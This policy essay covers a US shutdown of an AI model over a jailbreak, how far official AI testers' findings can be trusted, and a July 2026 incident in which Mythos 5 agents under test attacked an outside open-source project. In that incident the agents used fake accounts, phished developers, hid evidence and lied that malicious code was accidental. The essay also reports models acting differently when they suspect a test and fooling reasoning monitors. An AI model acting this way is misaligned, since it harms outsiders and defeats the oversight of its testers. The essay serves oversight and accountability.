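Allied governments learned that Washington could switch off a service their hospitals and companies were using. British MP Tom Tugendhat said dozens of British organisations had lost access overnight. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier accepted that such models raised cybersecurity concerns but said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. In France, Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau called the ban a "wake-up call" and urged Europeans to support companies such as Mistral.

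Read literally, the directive also barred researchers from a friendly government, Britain, who were still testing Fable 5's safeguards for AISI, when another opinion on those safeguards would have been most useful. In September the White House asked American companies to keep new models from AISI until US officials had reviewed them.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours closer scrutiny of AI, criticised how the administration had acted. He told CyberScoop that restrictions on exporting frontier models might sometimes be justified, but that they needed a "transparent, risk-based process". He called for a law on testing and approving such models. Anthropic similarly said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process.

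Developers felt the effect without a new law. One person familiar with the matter told Axios the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would not want to cross the White House. An administration official said any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the government, to make sure the national security agencies were prepared for it. This sounds close to compulsory review, although the 2 June framework was apparently voluntary.

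Anthropic promised more cooperation when it got its models back. Some of these commitments extended work it was already doing:

- **Early access.** Designated government partners would receive major new models and their safeguards before broad release, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside the testers.
- **Warnings.** The company would tell the government promptly about significant jailbreaks and show it reports on misuse before publishing them.
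- **Resources.** Anthropic would set up teams to work on the government's priorities and supply computing power for its tests.

All of this gives the government information and help, but the published commitments don't require it to publish what it finds. Officials could therefore learn much more about Anthropic's safeguards without the public learning anything.

The classifier that Anthropic trained to block the technique also flags more harmless requests. Fable 5's original safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but Anthropic gave no new rate. Many of the wrongly flagged requests come from people trying to make software safer. Moussouris argued that all AI models need to help defenders in exactly the way Amazon's researchers had described, or defenders won't keep up with attackers.

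When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had already found that Opus 4.8 could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and produce the same exploit demonstration, so someone who repeated Amazon's test might get much the same help from the older model. The classifier offers real protection only if the technique could also have drawn out abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks. The government feared that it could, while Anthropic said this had not happened. If Anthropic was right, users got more wrongful refusals and very little extra safety.

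### What earlier publication would have changed

The government could have published useful evidence without publishing the technique. A one-page statement could have named the version tested, confirmed that its safeguards were on, and given the number and difficulty of the flaws the model found. It could also have reported whether GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found the same flaws.

The government had time for a rough comparison with other public models. Anthropic said on the evening of 12 June that it had already confirmed that other public models could do what the report described, and government testers with the full report could probably have done the same in a day. Officials would then have known before acting that other models could give the same answers. They would have had to argue openly that the technique might draw out more than the report showed, and Anthropic would have known to test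 that claim.

A statement naming Amazon's technique as the cause of the order would also have kept AISI's finding out of the dispute. AISI had announced a result that was probably more serious than Amazon's, and had stated its limits in the system card. Readers then heard that AISI's result might have caused the order, which was based on Amazon's technique.

Publication might not have prevented the shutdown of Fable 5. If officials acted mainly because they distrusted Anthropic or suspected Chinese access to Mythos, a published comparison with GPT-5.5 would not have reassured them. But it would have made the jailbreak much harder to present as the only reason for the shutdown.

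thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* concludes that there was no real jailbreak, but still argues that Anthropic should have taken the model down when asked. It argues that the White House needs the power to demand this and deserves some deference when it asserts an emergency, because one day a company will insist that a dangerous model is fine. Anthropic could have complied under protest on Friday afternoon while both sides examined the evidence.

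In such an emergency, the government would have to wait until after the shutdown to publish. Commerce could have released a summary early the next week, when the model was offline and nobody could use the technique on it. Instead, the most detailed public account of Amazon's evidence that week came from an expert whom Anthropic had asked to read it.

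## Whose account of a model's safety is believed

In the Fable 5 dispute, the public had to decide whether to believe a government that published no evidence, a company with a product to protect, or an expert whom the company had picked. Hardly anyone could test the jailbreak themselves. The same is true of most claims about AI models, so people have to decide whose word to accept without checking it. Someone whose word others accept in this way has epistemic authority. Patients usually grant it to the radiologist who reads their X-rays, but they would be sensible to withdraw it if they learned that she owned the clinic selling them an operation.

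### Reasons to believe an official tester

Anthropic loses money if customers stop trusting Claude, while AISI, a government tester with no model to sell, earns nothing whether Claude passes or fails. But AISI works for ministers, who want investment from American AI companies, and its staff can be close to politicians. When the UK government announced AISI's first trends report in December 2025, it quoted Jade Leung, who was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. She called the report "the most robust public evidence from a government body so far". She may have been right, but she was praising her own institute's work. Someone with both jobs can explain test results accurately to the prime minister, but also has a reason to avoid results that embarrass the government.

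State testers may also know more about threats. AISI has argued that they are uniquely able to build national security information into their tests. If intelligence officers know which step in making a weapon terrorists usually fail at, testers can ask a model about that step. But outsiders then can't see the question or judge whether the answer was dangerous.

A public body can also compare companies. Developers can test their rivals' public products but rarely get versions with the safeguards off, whereas UK AISI has had such versions from both OpenAI and Anthropic. It gets them only as long as the companies agree, and other laboratories can't easily repeat its work. AISI publishes much of its testing software, but repeating its tests of Mythos 5 would also require the model without classifiers and with its full reasoning visible, which only Anthropic can supply.

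Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that AISI could be an "honest broker" because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Their argument is more convincing for technical standards than for findings about American models, since AISI briefly lost early access to those models at Washington's request.

Official findings still have value despite these objections, but the objections affect which findings deserve the most belief. AISI's criticism of a company it depends on is more credible than its praise of one. Similarly, OpenAI's admission that AISI had repeatedly broken GPT-5.6's safeguards is more credible than a claim that the safeguards had held would be.

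### How developers use official tests

A company's claim that its model was "tested by the UK AI Security Institute" (AISI) may be true, but a hurried buyer may read it as "approved by". Buyers are used to safety marks on products like kettles, which mean that the product passed. AISI doesn't award passes, and a company can mention a test even if its model did badly.

In 2024, AISI said its work offered no assurance that a model was safe or unsafe. In April 2026, it wrote that its sabotage results for four Claude models "should be interpreted cautiously", because its methods were still in development and models were increasingly aware of being tested. A company that quotes a good result can leave such warnings out. If the official body has published nothing, as with CAISI's reported praise of Fable 5's safeguards, readers can't check whether it attached a warning.

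OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra and AISI's own report cover the same testing programme but leave different impressions. The card summarised AISI's early result among OpenAI's own tests. AISI put the attacks in the title of its report and the comparison with earlier OpenAI models directly below it, then described recent incidents in which AI systems had attacked real targets. AISI was also fair to OpenAI, saying near the top that all the actions were simulated and that the classifiers were off.

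OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an unflattering result on launch day. But until AISI released its report 25 days later, anyone deciding whether to buy Astra had to rely on OpenAI's summary of the government's finding. Although AISI was still running experiments at the launch, it could have published a page of provisional results in its own words.

It is difficult to show that official findings change what people do. AISI published its results on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), security experts cited them widely, but citations are weaker evidence of influence than a decision such as cancelling a contract. AISI's unfavourable findings did not stop the launch of GPT-5.6, Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI blocked the specific attacks on GPT-5.6 before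 releasing it. In October 2026, British ministers proposed new powers to inspect AI companies, but they had a separate reason to do so because the White House had interrupted AISI's access a few weeks earlier.

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is not trying to impose requirements on developers but hopes its advice will inform later technical standards. One of AISI's findings did lead a developer to change its rules for outside testing within a month, but that finding concerned a failure in AISI's own laboratory.

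### What happened in July 2026

UK AISI reported in August that AI agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during a hacking challenge. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, which involved seven models. AISI was using the challenge to compare a new simulated computer network with an older one.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
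| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives nine of 43 runs for Mythos 5. The overall rate, 10 of 122 or about 8%, is less informative than the separate rates because it depends on how many runs AISI gave each model.

Even the 21% is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves, because the runs affected one another, and one agent's misbehaviour could make the next agent's easier. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused the accounts and materials it left behind. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* describes an agent that wrote rules for the others, including how to avoid using up their shared quota of requests.

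In the worst run, Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of an open-source project unrelated to the test. It submitted code containing hidden malware, endorsed the code from fake accounts and emailed the developers under false names. A GitHub user noticed the malware and said so publicly. Mythos 5 then rewrote the code's history to remove the evidence, claimed the malicious part was an accident and arranged more fake endorsements. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

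AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, so the agents had not broken out of anything. It had also not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat going beyond the task as the only way to solve the challenge, although agents with correct instructions sometimes misbehaved too.

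AISI also had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, when data left a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the misbehaviour had begun on 25 July.

AISI published its report on 4 August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, says that AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and changed how it designs them, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI could then resume most of its testing. For about two months, it had been unable to run its riskiest cyber tests on any new model a company might have offered.

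Each of the new precautions has a weakness. In September AISI simulated everything GPT-6 Astra encountered so that outsiders faced no danger, but Järviniemi and colleagues report that Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. Monitoring can also fail if it relies on a model's reasoning. When Anthropic tried its monitors on a separate attack by Mythos 5, those that review reasoning afterwards missed it because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably.

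### AISI's explanation and Anthropic's

In August, AISI blamed both its own test and the model's persistence. It said it couldn't yet tell how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. In its public statements that week, Anthropic focused on the testing. It told *Scientific American* that the field needed stronger shared standards for building and securing test environments. This was true, but it was also convenient for Anthropic, because its model had behaved worst.

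Anthropic had taken a similar position on 30 July about three other incidents, in which Claude models attacked real systems after an outside partner mistakenly left them connected to the internet. It called these closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic corrected this account after concluding that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. The correction did not cover AISI's incident, but it made a purely operational explanation of that incident harder to defend.

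On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of AISI's incident, and both found Mythos 5 partly at fault. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the model's behaviour severe. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that Mythos 5 had probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning it favoured whatever conclusion let it continue its task.

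For example, the maintainer's project contained a file named CLAUDE.md, which programmers use to give instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant. Mythos 5 often treated the file as evidence that the maintainer was a simulated character, although many human programmers have one in their projects. It also sometimes argued that its surroundings must be artificial because the date was 2026, even though Anthropic had released it in June of that year.

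The researchers compiled 15 types of invalid argument, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain the mistakes.

AISI suspects that training may have favoured models that reach convenient conclusions, but it had no access to the training data. Anthropic, which did have access, looked for the source of the biased reasoning seen in its own incidents. It found no single cause, and the bias did not increase during training, which counts somewhat against AISI's theory. Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for this. Although AISI may have more authority on how a model behaves in a test, the developer knows much more about how it trained the model.

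Both investigations also relied partly on the model's own account, which is a poor source. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer Claude models behaved better. In its September assessment, Anthropic attributes the improvement mainly to changes in training. AISI says the newer models may just be better at recognising when their alignment is being tested. The two differ partly in emphasis, since Anthropic was also cautious about applying results from simulations to real use. But the disagreement matters to customers, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test gives them little protection.

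Anthropic's own figures were less flattering to its models than those of AISI, the independent tester. In Anthropic's re-creation of a hacking challenge, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time. In AISI's simulated scenarios, Opus 5 attempted to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Anthropic's challenge had no permitted solution, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, a reader who always believed the independent tester over the company would have formed a more favorable view of the company's models.

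### How much of the blame belongs to the test

Outside experts disagreed about what the incident showed. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thought talk of AI "going rogue" could hide the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, was more worried about the models. He said companies have a huge financial incentive to prevent this behaviour and still haven't managed to. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the National Cyber Security Centre, criticised the lack of monitoring in this and similar incidents.

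The October experiments help separate the two causes. Järviniemi and colleagues returned to the point in the worst run where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 attempts. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

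A clear prohibition, which AISI hadn't given, would therefore probably have stopped most of the attacks. But a model that needs to be told not to attack someone it has good reason to think is real is also seriously flawed. The experiments began when Mythos 5 already had a plan under way, so they are better evidence of how hard the model was to stop than of how likely it was to start.

The researchers also placed eight models in the same 100 simulated scenarios, each with a clearly specified target.

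| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
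| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Every model faced the same scenarios, so the test's design can't explain the difference between 0% and 60%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it predicted that the attack would fail, so a more capable model that reasoned the same way might go ahead. Opus 4.8's measured rate may be too low, because it ran out of space for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

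The careless conditions and the model can both be at fault, and more blame for one doesn't have to mean less for the other. No agent could have reached a real person without internet access, but a different model might have caused no trouble under the same conditions. Whoever set up those conditions is responsible for them, but anyone considering using the model should still be told what it did.

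UK AISI said it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions to stay away from outsiders. This excuse is weak, because on 21 July, four days before the misbehaviour began, AISI had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a test is much less serious than deceiving a stranger, but the finding should have prompted AISI to reconsider giving models unrestricted internet access. AISI did admit that it had not revisited that decision quickly enough as models improved.

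### Did admitting the failure cost AISI trust?

Most outlets blamed the models in their headlines. Moon (2026) named both developers in the title *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, and The Record named Anthropic in its headline. Civil Service World wrote in its subheading that the models "went rogue". Willison was harder on the tester, writing that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies".

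AISI encouraged the first reading. The title of its report, *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing*, mentions only what the agents did. AISI also says in the report that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour "in a controlled evaluation", a phrase that fits poorly with a test in which an agent emailed strangers for days.

AISI could hardly have kept the incident secret. The malicious code was on a public website, a GitHub user had already identified it, and GitHub needed to know so that it could clean up and warn the people affected. But AISI also disclosed that its instructions were faulty and that it was slow to reconsider internet access, which outsiders would have struggled to discover. Those admissions are better evidence of its honesty than its disclosure of the attack.

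AISI declined to be interviewed by *Scientific American*. The Record asked the Cabinet Office whether anyone had contacted the police about possible offences under the Computer Misuse Act, and whether any of the people affected were considering legal action, but got no immediate reply. The Record describes the Cabinet Office as now overseeing AISI, while AISI's website places it within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the maintainer might not know which minister to complain to.

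The developers continued to work with AISI. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra with the cyber classifiers off within about a month of the August report. Anthropic told Axios that it looked forward to learning more about the incident with AISI (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026), and the two organisations later shared findings.

But the incidents also gave Anthropic a reason to set conditions for outside testers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says that the company had paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models. It had since resumed them under rules that it asked every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept:

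- Tests run without internet access by default.
- Testers confirm beforehand that the challenge is solvable.
- The instructions state what is out of bounds.
- A monitor watches each run and can stop it.

AISI's July test would have broken at least three of these rules. The rules are sensible, and AISI has adopted similar ones. But when a tester wants internet access for an unreleased model, Anthropic now helps decide whether the run would be safe enough. A company could use such a rule to block a test it doesn't want, and a government tester would find it harder to object after July.

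The Commons business committee's November report treated AISI's lack of legal powers to obtain models as a gap in Britain's approach. The committee's MPs would have been unlikely to want more official testing if they had lost faith in it after the July incident, though the report was not a verdict on that incident.

Hobbhahn thought AISI was right to disclose the incident, although he agreed that it should have had proper monitoring from the start. AISI reported mistakes that it could have left out, so it is reasonable to trust its honesty more and to believe its account of its next test more readily. The mistakes also make it reasonable to trust its competence less, so its assurance that the next test is safely contained deserves closer checking than it did before July.

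### What would let outsiders check an official finding

**A published protocol** lets readers dispute particular steps of a test without accepting or rejecting the whole result. Järviniemi and colleagues published the edited summary they gave to the models and their 15 types of invalid argument, with the reason for rejecting each. A programmer who thinks one of those arguments is reasonable can say so. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first guidance document from the international network that shares evaluation methods. Members can repeat one another's work more easily if they describe their tests in the same way.

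**A second laboratory** can find errors that the first one's methods hide. In AISI's October study, Claude Opus 5 again ran the simulations and also classified the models' behaviour. It was one of the models under test, so some of the behaviour it classified was its own. Another laboratory could use a different company's model to classify the behaviour and see whether the ranking changed.

AISI has asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review the July incident independently, and said in its October study that it was giving METR the transcripts. Anthropic's experience suggests that preparing for such a review can itself uncover incidents. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents like its first three. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it.

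The public can also check transcripts. Anthropic published the full transcript of one of Mythos 5's other attacks so that outsiders could analyse it themselves. AISI has more reason to be cautious, because its transcripts contain details of the people Mythos 5 tried to deceive. It let only a few researchers at each organisation read the unredacted versions, but it could publish the transcripts with the personal details removed.

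A developer's reply is more useful if it contains evidence. On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the same incident. They agreed about Mythos 5's reasoning but gave different weight to training in explaining the newer models' improvement. Because the researchers had discussed their findings while they worked, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately, but it is still much more informative than a company spokesperson's sentence about unusual test conditions.

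Corrections should explain what went wrong. Anthropic's September correction restated its July claim and explained why the evidence hadn't supported it, all in the main text. AISI may have to make a correction too. When the UK government announced the first trends report in December 2025, it said that no models in AISI's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". AISI has since begun searching about 40,000 records of past tests for misbehaviour its staff may have missed. If it finds a case from before the announcement, the government should correct the press release as well as the technical record, which most people who read the release will never open.
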